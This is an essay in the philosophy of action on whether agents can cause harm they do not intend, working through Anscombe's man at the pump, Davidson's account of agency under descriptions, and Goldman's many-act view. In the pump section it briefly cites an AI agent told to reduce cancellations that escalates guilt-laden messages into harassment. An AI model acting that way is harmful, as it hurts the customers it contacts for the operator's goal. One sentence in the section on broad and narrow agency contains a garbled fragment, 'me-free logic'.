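# Agency without intention: how an agent can cause harm it does not intend

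## Agents, intentions and unintended harm: the terms of the question

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the use of that capacity. Since the 1950s, most philosophers of action have started from cases of people doing things on purpose, such as shutting a door or signing a lease. But people also cause many things they do not intend, some of them harmful. For example, a cook might serve a dish to a guest without knowing that the guest is allergic to it, and the guest might end up in hospital.

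Discussions of harm without intention tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether an agent can cause a harm it does not intend, and the second is whether something with no intentions at all can be an agent.

The example of the cook shows that agents can cause harm they do not intend. No serious account of action denies this, though philosophers argue about how to describe such harm and whom to blame for it. The example does not help decide whether there are agents without intentions, because the cook intended to make dinner, please the guest and use up the prawns, and the illness was an unintended result of doing so. In a case of agency without intention, something would act with no intention behind the action, and philosophers disagree about nearly every candidate, from bacteria to robots. An awkward intermediate case is a person who has intentions in general but, on a particular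 occasion, does something that none of them seems to explain.

### The broad and the narrow sense of agency

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest known use in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it means a force capable of acting on matter. We still use the word this way in "cleaning agent." In this broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, since any two things that affect each other also act on each other.

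In *Agents and their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman say they think the broad sense is the right one for philosophy too. They take an agent to be something or someone that makes things happen, so acid that dissolves a lump of zinc is an agent. The philosopher Richard Taylor had argued that the acid is not an agent, because it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that acid cannot choose whether to use its power. The acid still has the power and uses it, which on their view is all an agent needs. People who act intentionally are then one kind of agent among many.

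In the narrow sense of agency, only beings with intentions act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces this usage to Aristotle and Hume and, in recent philosophy, mainly to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's papers from 1963 onwards. In this sense, acid that dissolves zinc causes the change but is not an agent.

Luca Ferrero gives the main objection to the broad sense of agency in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022). If agency is just making things happen, then the sun exercises it when it burns someone's skin, and so does vinegar when it curdles milk. Ferrero treats "agency" as a term of art that should account for a difference we already rely on, between what merely happens and what someone or something does. For example, it would be a practical mistake to dodge a dog chasing you the way you would dodge a ball flying at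 you, because the dog will correct its course.

Alvarez and Hyman seem to me-free logic to have the better of Taylor, 

since a thing can have a power without having any choice about using it. But a sense of "agent" that covers every cause cannot by itself tell the dog from the ball. Alvarez and Hyman can sort agents into kinds, and then whatever does the sorting carries the weight.

Some cases also fall between the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* begins with a fire, which is active in burning a log. Ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a way the fire does not. People who phone a friend or knit a sweater do something different again, which many philosophers since Plato have regarded as an exercise of reason. We can call the fire an agent, but little follows from doing so. The ants and the cat are the more interesting candidates for agency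 without intention.

"Agent" can also mean either a kind of being or a role that something plays on an occasion. Ferrero points out that if a spasm moves my neighbour's arm, my neighbour is still an agent in the way that people generally are, but is not the agent of that movement. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, holds that only the role matters: a boxer is the agent of the punch he lands and the "patient", the one acted upon, of the punch he takes. Questions about harm concern the role, because the fact that the cook is an agent does not show that making the guest ill was something the cook did.

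### The standard conception

Philosophers call the dominant version of the narrow view the standard conception of action. On this conception, every action either is intentional or derives from an intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason.

Because of the word "derives", the standard conception covers the cook's case. The cook served the dish intentionally, and making the guest ill derives from serving it, so making the guest ill is also something the cook did, though unintentionally. In Davidson's terms, the act is intentional under the description "serving dinner" and unintentional under the description "making the guest ill". This rests on an argument about how one act can fit several descriptions. A non-intentional action would be one that was intentional under no description, and on the standard conception there are none.

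The standard conception allows unintended harm and rules out agents without intentions. It does not settle what makes an action intentional. The best-known answer is the causal theory of action, on which the right mental states must cause the action in the right way, but one can accept the standard conception and reject that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency suggests reading the causal theory as an account of one central kind of agency, which would leave room for simpler kinds that need no mental states. Much of the disagreement over non-human agents depends on whether the standard conception covers all agency or only human agency.

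Anscombe's book never uses the word "agency", which has become more common in philosophy only recently. In the *Philosopher's Index*, a database of philosophical publications, 678 titles from 1960 to 1989 contained "action" and 75 contained "agency". From 1990 to 2014, the figures were 1,230 and 597. The word's use grew partly because more philosophers came to resist equating agency with intentional action.

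### Intention and the words around it

An event is something that happens, such as a pipe bursting or an arm going up. An action is something an agent does. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, an event has occurred, but on the usual view the sleeper has not performed the action of raising an arm. Most philosophers think actions are a kind of event. Alvarez and Hyman think an action is the causing of an event, and so not itself an event, though they grant that the distinction doesn't matter for most purposes.

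To intend something is to be set on it, either as an end or as a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms. On Monday, a man may intend to pump water on Tuesday, which is an intention for the future. On Tuesday he moves the pump handle with the intention of filling the cistern, which is the second form, and he pumps intentionally, which is the third. Wanting something is weaker than any of these, since a man can want to go home all afternoon without intending to leave.

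Which creatures have intentions depends on how demanding the definition of intention is. Ferrero distinguishes a weak sense of "intentional", which applies to purposive behaviour in general, including that of many animals, from a strong sense that requires grasping a goal as a goal, planning, and being ready to give reasons. A dog might have intentions only in the weak sense. Two philosophers can therefore agree on everything a dog does and still disagree about whether it is an agent without intentions.

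A result is foreseen if the agent expects it, and it is a foreseen side effect if the agent also wants it neither as an end nor as a means. Suppose the man at the pump works for pay and carries on after learning that the water is poisonous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to harm them. On another view, mentioned in the encyclopedia's notes on agency, foreseen side effects of this sort are neither intentional nor unintentional. Either way, ordinary language can mislead, because "he did not intend it" may not mean the same as "he did not do it intentionally". It is safer to call a harm unintended when the agent wants it neither as an end nor as a means, whether or not the agent foresees it.

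"Voluntary" marks a different contrast, roughly between choice and compulsion. In Hyman's example, someone who treads on an ant while crossing the garden takes the step voluntarily. He also kills the ant, but not voluntarily, because he is unaware of it. Conversely, a child who is happy to be carried by a parent goes along voluntarily without doing anything. So a test for what is voluntary is not a test for what is an action.

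Intentionality is the power of minds and mental states to be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and warns against confusing it with intention. The pumping man's belief that the cistern is half full has intentionality because it is about the cistern, and so does his fear of losing his job, but neither is an intention. Intentions are one class of such states, with a special role in producing action. Most of the confusion comes from the adjective, because an "intentional action" has to do with intention, while an "intentional state" is usually any state that is about something. Evidence that an animal or a machine has states about its surroundings is not yet evidence that it intends anything.

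### Harm

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes this account as a main contender among definitions of harm, but it has trouble with omissions. In an example from the paper, Robin is worse off because Batman does not give him golf clubs, yet Batman has not harmed him.

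A large advantage of this working definition is that it refers to neither agents nor intentions. Whether the guest was harmed depends on how the guest would have fared with a different dinner. One can establish that first, then ask whether anything acted and what, if anything, it intended.

### One pump, seven cases

In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into a house whose occupants run a murderous state. The versions below leave out the politics and vary other details, but in each one the same poison reaches the same people and leaves them worse off.

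| Variant | What happens | How the harm figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man pumps in order to kill the household | He wants it |
| 2 | A man knows of the poison and pumps for his pay | He expects it but does not want it |
| 3 | A man pumps without knowing of the poison | He has no idea of it |
| 4 | A man does not know, because he ignored a posted warning | He has no idea of it, but could have had |
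| 5 | A man pumps from habit, on a day he meant not to pump | He does not want it, and had not meant to pump |
| 6 | An automatic controller runs the pump | Unclear whether a controller can want or expect anything |
| 7 | A flood carries the poison in | There is no one to want or expect it |

The man who pumps in order to kill is the benchmark case, and an account of action that cannot handle it has an immediate problem. The man who pumps for his pay makes the same movements with the same knowledge, so comparing the two tests how much can depend on the difference between aiming at a death and expecting one.

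In variant 3, the man does not know that he is poisoning the household, and the question is whether poisoning it is still something he does. Both the standard conception and the broad sense of agency imply that it is, the first because he intends to pump and the second because he causes the poisoning. In variant 4, his state of mind at the pump is the same, but he is in it because he ignored a warning. This variant tests whether a failure to notice belongs in the description of what he did or only affects how far he is to blame.

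Variant 5 is the human case that most challenges the standard conception. The man has intentions, including one not to pump that day, but his arm works the handle anyway. To count the pumping as an action, a defender of the standard conception has to find a description under which it is intentional. If there is no such description, either the man is not acting or the standard conception is false.

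With the controller, it matters whose intention is in question. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) uses the narrow sense of agency, which requires an intention of one's own. It concludes that AI systems, at least short of artificial general intelligence, have no agency in a meaningful sense because their intentions come from outside. Computer scientists, however, use "agent" for software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls harm by such software "unintentional" when the operator, the person or firm deploying it, does not seek the harmful outcome. One of its examples is a program told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. That definition depends only on what the operator intends and leaves open whether the software has a mind. At the pump, a murderer might have installed the controller,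 in which case somebody intends the deaths even if the machine intends nothing. Variant 6 sets aside the intentions of the owner and installer to test what to say about the controller itself.

The flood serves as a check on the other answers. In the broad sense of "act", it acts on the house just as acid acts on zinc. Anyone who counts the controller as an agent has to either say what it has that the flood lacks, or accept the flood as an agent too and explain what "agent" then adds to "cause".

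## Anscombe on intentional action and what falls outside it

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote *Intention* while publicly opposing Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rachael Wiseman argues that the book grew out of that dispute and others like it. Yet it contains very little ethics. Anscombe wanted to clarify what it is to do something intentionally before anyone argued over blame, and she did this by examining how people answer when asked why they are doing something.

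### The question "Why?"

Anscombe thought it was circular to define an intentional action as one done for a reason, because "reason for acting" is no easier to explain than "intentional action". People also use the word "reason" for explanations that don't give a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may explain that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. Someone who kills a man may explain that he killed her father. Both explanations cite an earlier event, but only the second gives a reason for acting, so reasons can't be distinguished from causes by whether they come before the action.

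Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, which she explained partly by listing replies that show the question does not apply. One is "I was not aware I was doing that." In an example reprinted on a teaching page, God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man is sawing a plank. He may know this without knowing that the plank is oak, that it belongs to Smith, or that his saw is squeaking. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act, but if he does not know the plank is Smith's, "Why?" applies to the act only under the first description. The question also does not apply if he has found out only by observation that he is doing the thing.

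Another refusal is "It was involuntary." This risks circularity again, since "involuntary" seems to need the same explanation as "intentional". Anscombe avoided this by identifying a class of involuntary movements without using either word. She started from the fact that people know some things about their bodies without observation, as they usually know whether their legs are crossed. A person also knows without observation that their body has jerked on the edge of sleep, but could learn the cause only by investigating, as a physiologist would. Movements that fit this pattern are involuntary, and the definition mentions neither intentions nor reasons.

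The woman who knocked over the cup does not fit the pattern, because she knows straight away what made her jump. Anscombe called such causes mental causes. Narboux (2020) points out in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* that they do not distinguish involuntary actions from others. Someone who walks up and down because a military band has excited him is also moved by a mental cause, yet he is walking intentionally.

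Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket, which is a proper question even when the answer is nil. But if nobody ever gave reasons, there would be no such question as "Why?" and no concept of intentional action.

A person who does give a reason may cite a past event, such as a brother's death they are avenging, interpret the action, as in "out of friendship", or name a further aim. Anscombe insists that in all these cases the person is not reporting something extra that was present when they acted. To call an action intentional is to say that it has a place in this pattern of questions and answers.

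### Knowing what one is doing

According to Anscombe, people also know their own intentional actions without observation. If you watch someone writing on a board, you have to look to find out what the words are, but the writer does not. This claim is bolder than the one about crossed legs, because writing on a board is a public event and can go wrong, for example if the chalk leaves no mark. A critic could say that the writer knows only her intention without looking, and has to look to know what is on the board.

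Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list does not match, the list may be right and the man has bought the wrong things. Anscombe called this a mistake in the performance. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopping list, because it sets the standard the action has to meet.

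Anscombe called this practical knowledge. Her best-known description of it, taken from Thomas Aquinas, is that it is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge derives from the things known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action takes "cause" here to mean a formal cause, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A man working a pump handle is intentionally filling a cistern, and not just exercising his arm, because he understands what he is doing as filling a cistern. Philosophers still dispute whether Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge produces the body's movements.

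### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's original story, one man poisons the water and another pumps it to a house where party chiefs live. The poisoner has calculated that better people will take power if the chiefs die, and he has told the pumping man about both the poison and the calculation. The poison builds up in the body, and nobody notices its effects until they can no longer be cured. As the man pumps, his muscles contract and his arm goes up and down, casting a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face from one spot. The pump clicks rhythmically.

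Anscombe describes a man working a pump and asks what he is doing. Any true description with him as its subject is an answer, and Aucouturier (2022), in *Human action*, quotes some of the less obvious ones: he is earning wages, supporting a family and wearing away the soles of his shoes. Asking him "Why?" helps to pick out the descriptions under which his action is intentional. If someone asks why he is tapping out that rhythm, for example, he may reply that he didn't know he was. On Anscombe's view, the tapping is the same action as his intentional pumping, under a description he was unaware of. God and the Good Life labels the tapping "non-intentional", which might wrongly suggest a separate action with no intention behind it.

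Asking "Why?" puts the remaining descriptions in order. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, pumping because he is replenishing the house's water supply, and replenishing it because he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action and the intention with which he does it under the narrower description. As Narboux explains, the last answer swallows up the earlier ones, since it would also tell us why he is moving his arm. Asking "How?" gives the series in reverse, from the poisoning back to the arm movement.

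He is poisoning them in order to get better people into power, but it would be odd to say that he is now, at the pump, getting better people into power. Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, discusses this difference between what someone is doing and what they are doing it for, using another of Anscombe's examples. Someone may be going to London in order to make an uncle change his will without yet making him change it. The journey is a small part of what it would take, and there is no regular way of getting uncles to change their wills. So the man's aims extend beyond what he is now doing. They are also limited, because he cannot be pumping in order to poison the household if he accepts that pumping won't poison it.

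The poisoning belongs to the series, so the deaths do not count as unintended harm. The man may regret them and see them only as necessary for a decent government, but he still intends them because they are his means of achieving it.

### Pumping for the pay

Anscombe then changes the man's answer. When asked why he filled the cistern with poisoned water, he says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe concludes that he intentionally replenishes the water supply but does not intentionally replenish it with poisoned water, even though he knows the water is poisoned.

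Narboux explains the reasoning. The man's only end is his pay, and his means to it is doing his usual job. Supplying poisoned water is not part of that job, so he does not do it to earn his pay, and he has no other end that it could serve. A person could intelligibly whistle for no reason, but not supply poisoned water. The poisoning therefore has no place in the order of his means and ends.

This argument depends on how he earns the money. If his employer paid a bonus for poisoned water, he would be supplying it intentionally, as a means of earning the bonus, however little he cared about the people in the house.

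Anscombe attacked the idea, which she found in Christian moral writing, that people can "direct" their intentions by performing an inner act. A man who pumps to kill and a man who pumps for his wages may look exactly alike while they are pumping. But if the difference between them were a private act of intending, the murderer could say to himself, "What I mean to be doing is earning my living", and from then on he would merely foresee the deaths.

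Anscombe objects that what a man says about his intentions has to fit the rest of what he does. If he claims to be doing his usual job, it must actually be his usual job. If he calls one of the household away from the spring just as she is about to notice something odd about the water, he needs a believable reason other than to stop her finding out. Anscombe accepts that sometimes everything else will fit, and his own answer will be the only sign left of what he intends. This probably accounts for much of the appeal of the idea that intending is an inner act. But his answer counts as evidence only because so much else about the situation fits it.

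None of this excuses the man, since he could be a murderer even if he does not intend the poisoning. In a later paper that Narboux quotes, Anscombe considers an arsonist who is indifferent to the people inside the building he sets alight. If they die, she says, he has murdered them just as surely as if he had aimed at their deaths. She did think the distinction between intending and foreseeing a harm sometimes affects guilt, which put her at odds with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but she does not rely on that distinction here.

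### Voluntary without being intentional

Towards the end of the book, Anscombe lists what the wage-earner does to the household as voluntary but not intentional. Her list has four headings. The first three each cover one kind of thing that is voluntary without being intentional. Under the fourth, she says only that every intentional action is also voluntary.

The first category is mere physical movements. Someone fiddling with a pen, for example, may be able to say only that it was a casual movement or that she doesn't know why she did it. Anscombe also includes movements that people don't consider as they make them but could describe if they did. Tying one's shoelaces involves many such movements, as Narboux notes, and most people have to imagine the motions before they can say what their fingers do.

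The next category covers things the agent knows will accompany an intentional action and could have prevented by giving up the action. The poisoning belongs here when the man pumps to earn his pay. Aucouturier gives the example of wearing down one's shoes during a walk.

The last kind is not the person's own doing at all. If someone on the bank pushes a punt out into the river, and the woman lying in it is pleased and does nothing to stop it, her drifting out is voluntary.

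Anscombe's treatment of fiddling with a pen is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. She says that an action is intentional if "Why?" has an answer within a certain range, and that "for no particular reason" is within it. By that test, fiddling should be intentional. Narboux considers two attempts to remove the conflict. Roger Teichmann takes Anscombe to require an answer that gives an actual reason, but that contradicts the criterion as she states it. John Schwenkler takes her to be remarking only that people are not inclined to call such movements intentional, but she says outright in an earlier passage that when someone does not know why he did a thing, the action is voluntary rather than intentional. Narboux thinks the answer has something to do with fiddling being a mere physical movement, but he does not claim to have solved the problem. The problem matters for harm without intention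 because an idle or habitual movement can work a pump handle as well as a deliberate one.

Narboux also makes a good case that Anscombe was not offering a theory of the voluntary. Her headings give sufficient conditions for something to be voluntary rather than intentional, but she never says they are the only ones. Nor do they sort events into two groups, since one event can be voluntary under one description and not under another. The list leaves out omissions, and it leaves out ignorance because everything on it is something the person knows about. Yet Anscombe later wrote that people can do things voluntarily, though not intentionally, without knowing it. For example, a man might commit bigamy because he never checked whether his first wife was dead, or a driver might go through a town at 90 miles an hour without it occurring to him that he could kill someone.

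In these later papers, Anscombe equates "human action" with voluntary action, in a sense that applies only to beings who have reached the stage of deliberation and choice. She says that acts of carelessness, negligence and omission can be human actions without being intentional. Aucouturier stresses that Anscombe does not add, as Davidson does, that every action must be intentional under at least one description. A night watchman who falls asleep when he could and should have stayed awake is a better test of this difference than the speeding driver, who is at least driving intentionally. The watchman has voluntarily failed to keep watch, in Anscombe's sense, but he may be doing nothing intentionally while he sleeps. If Aucouturier is right, Anscombe did not hold the standard conception of action, although philosophers often trace it to both her and Davidson.

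### The carbon copier

Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe concerns what an agent has to know to act intentionally. In *Agency* (1971), he imagines a man trying to make ten copies by writing on the top sheet of a pile with carbon paper between the sheets. The man presses hard, but he does not know whether the writing is getting through to the last sheet. Davidson holds that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally. If he is right, people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

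How much this damages Anscombe depends on how good the arguments for requiring knowledge are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several. One begins from the reply "I was not aware I was doing that." The entry points out that people use this reply when they were completely unaware of what they were doing, so it does not show that intentional action requires knowledge. The copier does have the ten copies in mind, and if someone asked why he was making them, he could answer at once that the committee has ten members. He therefore passes the "Why?" test but fails the knowledge condition, so a person can meet one of these parts of Anscombe's account without meeting the other.

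Another argument is that people who are doing something intentionally are in a position to assert that they are doing it, and that people should assert only what they know. The copier seems to be a counterexample to the first premise, because all he can properly assert is that he is trying to make ten copies.

A more promising defence starts from the fact that actions take time. Michael Thompson has emphasised that someone can be baking a loaf of bread while sitting and reading the paper. Someone can also make a mistake during an action and still be doing it. Suppose the copier plans to check the sheets and write over them again if the last one is too faint. Then even while he is producing a faint copy, he is making ten copies and knows that he is. He is unsure only whether this attempt will be enough. The defence seems to work for this copier.

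It does not help with a copier who has a single try and must hand over the pile without looking. Anscombe's defenders can compare him to someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win. If the ticket wins, the buyer gets what he wanted, but he did not win intentionally. Others weaken the condition. The copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and it may be enough for an agent to know what he is doing under some such description.

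The comparison with the lottery is hard to accept when the result is a death. Suppose the man who pumps in order to kill doubts that the poison is strong enough, and he cannot check whether it is working because its effects stay hidden until it is too late. If the household dies, he has killed them intentionally despite his doubts. Unlike the ticket buyer, he used a method suited to the purpose, and it worked in the way he meant it to. Weakening the condition allows this killing to count as intentional, but Anscombe would then have to give up the claim that agents know their actions under every description under which those actions are intentional. Even the weaker condition can require that a person have some idea of a result in order to bring it about intentionally.

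### The man who does not know, and the limits of the test

In Anscombe's third pump variant, the man has no idea that the water is poisoned. If asked why he was poisoning the household, he would truthfully say that he was not aware of it, and the question would not apply. But on Anscombe's account, poisoning the household is the same action as filling the cistern, so all three men poison the household. The murderer does it intentionally, and the man who wants his pay does it voluntarily but not intentionally. The man who knows nothing does not do it intentionally, and he does it voluntarily only if he is to blame for his ignorance.

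Her account does not explain what makes any of these men an agent. Asking someone "Why?" in her sense assumes that they can act for reasons, and the replies she considers come from people who can talk. Yet she also ascribed intentions to a cat stalking a bird. Something in the cat's behaviour must then play the role that answers play for people, but the "Why?" test does not show how much of such behaviour a creature needs to count as an agent. Her later notion of human action does not help either, because it assumes a being that can deliberate and choose. An automatic controller running the pump gives no answer when asked why it is poisoning the household. This differs from the man's reply, "I was not aware of that", and the test cannot settle whether the controller is an agent.

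## Davidson on unintentional action: one act under several descriptions

Anscombe's question "Why?" sorts the descriptions of what someone is doing, but it presupposes that the person is doing something. Donald Davidson's "Agency" (1971), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), is about the prior question of which events in a person's life are things the person does and which merely happen to them. Grammar does not settle this, because "I danced" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only the dancing is an action. The verb often doesn't settle it either, since "he rolled out of bed" could mean that he got up or that he fell.

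### Three ways of spilling coffee

If a man spills his coffee on purpose, he is clearly the agent of the spill. Davidson generalises from this that whatever people do intentionally is their action.

Now suppose the man empties his cup on purpose, believing it contains tea, when it actually contains coffee. He does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still something he does. People can therefore be the agents of things they do not do intentionally.

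Finally, suppose someone jiggles the man's hand and the coffee slops out. We can still say that he spilled his coffee, but the spilling is not his action.

The man who expected tea and the man with the jiggled hand both lack any intention to spill coffee, so that cannot be the difference between them. Davidson's explanation is that the man who expected tea was doing something intentionally, namely emptying his cup. The argument also needs the premise that emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are the same event under two descriptions. Otherwise the intention would belong to one event and the spill would be another. The conclusion is a formula:

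> A person is the agent of an event if and only if what they did was intentional under some description.

The man whose hand was jiggled was intentionally holding a cup, but that doesn't make the spill his action, because holding the cup and spilling it are different events. Davidson makes a similar point about a man who trips over a rug on the way to breakfast. His intentional walking causes the trip, so he has tripped himself, which is an unintentional action. The trip is an effect of that action, not an action itself.

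The formula also covers mistakes. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, because misreading means failing at what one is trying to do. But misreading a sign is still reading it, and the person does that intentionally. Similarly, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*.

Like the man who expected tea, the man in variant 3 is the agent of something he knows nothing about. He is the agent of the poisoning because he fills the cistern intentionally. If someone had seized his arm and used it to work the handle, the poisoning would not have been his action.

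Davidson agrees with Anscombe that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, but adds that whether it is someone's action does not depend on the description. Hamlet intends to kill the man behind the curtain but does not intend to kill Polonius. They are the same man, so killing Polonius is Hamlet's action. The man at the pump therefore can't deny that he poisoned people on the grounds that he thought he was only filling a cistern. He can offer his ignorance as an excuse, which fits Davidson's remark that people typically mention intentions to excuse or justify and mention agency to accuse.

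### The accordion effect

A man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. Because, in Davidson's words, "an agent causes what his actions cause," the man flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler. His finger movement has to be intentional under some description, but beyond that his intentions make no difference to what he did.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg had named this the accordion effect in 1965, because a description of an action can stretch to include its consequences or shrink to leave them out. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, retells Feinberg's main example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him.

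An unintended result counts as something the agent did only if the chain of events leading to it began with something he did intentionally. If an officer presses a button to have a steward bring him tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, then the officer has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the button instead, he has not sunk the ship, even though it still sinks.

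Davidson suggests that the accordion effect is a mark of agency because it applies only to agents. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. We also say that the ball broke it, but Davidson treats this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. This is weak evidence, because people readily say that a storm blacked out a town when it blew a tree onto a power line. Davidson could call that shorthand too, but then we would need to know which things are agents before we could apply the test.

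Davidson had hoped that causation would explain agency without any appeal to intention. Causation explains how a person who moves a finger comes to have alerted a prowler, but it does not explain what makes the finger movement the person's own. Suppose we say that the person causes the movement. If this causing is a further event, we have to ask whether that event is an action, and the same problem arises for it. If it is not a further event, "he caused the movement" means no more than "he made the movement". Davidson ended the paper without an analysis of agency that avoids appealing to intention.

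### One act or several

A queen moves her hand, pours poison into the king's ear and so kills him. Davidson argues that she has performed only one action. Once she has moved her hand, she doesn't have to do anything else for the king to die. Moving her hand was doing something that caused his death, and doing something that causes a person's death is killing them. "Pouring the poison" and "killing the king" describe her action by its effects, but the effects are not parts of it. "We never do more than move our bodies," Davidson concludes, and "the rest is up to nature." He later added that the remark is misleading out of context. People do build dams and murder one another, but on his view these are not actions in addition to their bodily movements.

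Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. On the one-act view, playing the piano, putting Dolly to sleep and waking Molly are the same act. Alvin Goldman thinks they are several acts. In *Action and Crime* (1994), he relies on the principle that if two things are one, they must share all their properties. The playing caused Molly to wake, but it seems false that putting Dolly to sleep caused her to wake.

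The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the one-act view, replies that such sentences are true and only sound odd. He compares them to saying that the most discussed event of the decade caused a lot of discussion. Goldman answers that the sentence about the event sounds odd because it repeats itself, while the sentence about Dolly and Molly isn't repetitive.

Goldman also appeals to the word "by". John alerts a burglar by turning on a floodlight. If alerting the burglar is the same act as moving his finger, then John moves his finger by turning on the floodlight, which is absurd. Terence Parsons has suggested the possible reply that "by" may not express a relation between acts. Goldman thinks it does. On his view, a person's acts form a tree with a bodily movement at the root, and each act "generates" the acts above it. Ned's playing generates both putting Dolly to sleep and waking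 Molly, but neither generates the other.

On Goldman's view, a person performs many more acts than we would ordinarily count. If a man who is tense after a quarrel answers the phone with a very loud "hello", saying "hello" and saying it very loudly are two acts, because his tension caused the loudness but not the greeting. Moore objects that this makes even the laziest people very busy. Goldman replies that being busy depends on effort, not on how many acts one performs.

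The slow poison at the pump also makes it hard to say when a killing takes place. If the killing is just the pumping, it is over before anyone has died. But if it lasts until the deaths, a poisoner who dies before his victims is still killing them after his own death. Goldman points out that someone who counts several acts need not accept the longer timing, so this puzzle does not settle which of the two views is right.

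Alvarez and Hyman also deny that doing one thing by doing another is typically a single action. But this disagreement matters little for unintended harm. Goldman's version of the formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, counts something as an action if it is identical with an intentional action or generated by one. The man who unknowingly pumps poisoned water therefore poisons the household on either view, whether the poisoning is the pumping under another description, as Davidson holds, or a second act that the pumping generates, as Goldman holds.

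### The controller and the flood

The flood in variant 7 does nothing intentionally under any description. By Davidson's formula, it therefore causes the poisoning but is not the agent of it, like the wave that throws the officer against the button.

To apply the formula to the automatic controller in variant 6, we have to replace "person" with "thing" and ask whether the controller has any intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two broad approaches to this question. Daniel Dennett attributes mental states to something whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the causal theory of action also require it to have the right internal states with the right content. Davidson himself came to hold that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude both the controller and Anscombe's cat.

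If the controller has no intentions, it is an instrument, like Jones's bat, and an engineer who switched it on without knowing about the poison would have poisoned the household unintentionally. If the controller does have intentions, an intention to fill the cistern would be enough to make it the agent of the poisoning, even if it didn't intend to harm anyone. The same is true of the man who doesn't know about the poison.

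### Reasons as causes

The formula uses the word "intentionally" without explaining it, but Davidson had offered an explanation in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the paper that launched the modern causal theory of action. On his account, people who act for a reason have a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and believe that what they are doing is of that kind. The man who pumps for his pay wants to earn money and believes that pumping will earn it. Davidson calls the attitude and belief together the "primary reason" for the action and holds that this reason causes the action.

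Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes he can get both at the barber's. Either desire gives him a reason to go, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson thinks the only way to explain the difference is that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for a soda did not.

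Followers of Wittgenstein, such as A. I. Melden, had argued that reasons could not be causes. Melden thought that a cause had to be logically independent of its effect, but a driver's raised arm counts as an intentional signal only if the driver wants to signal. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between descriptions of the reason and the action. By definition, a sunburn is caused by the sun, but the sun and the burn are still separate things, and one causes the other.

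This reply is convincing against Melden, but it does not show that only causes can pick out the reason someone acted on. Some philosophers pick out the reason by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. These philosophers hold that facts about what she would have done depend on her purposes, not on what caused her to eat. Causal theorists can reply that these facts need explaining, and that causes explain them well.

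Many later causal theorists add an intention between the reasons and the movement. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth and know that this requires a trip to the dentist, but will not set off until they intend to go.

### When the right causes work in the wrong way

Davidson also described one of the best-known problems for his theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. Because they would also make sense of letting go, a simple causal theory implies that he dropped the man intentionally. But he never chose to let go, and the loosening seems no more his action than a spill caused by someone jiggling his hand.

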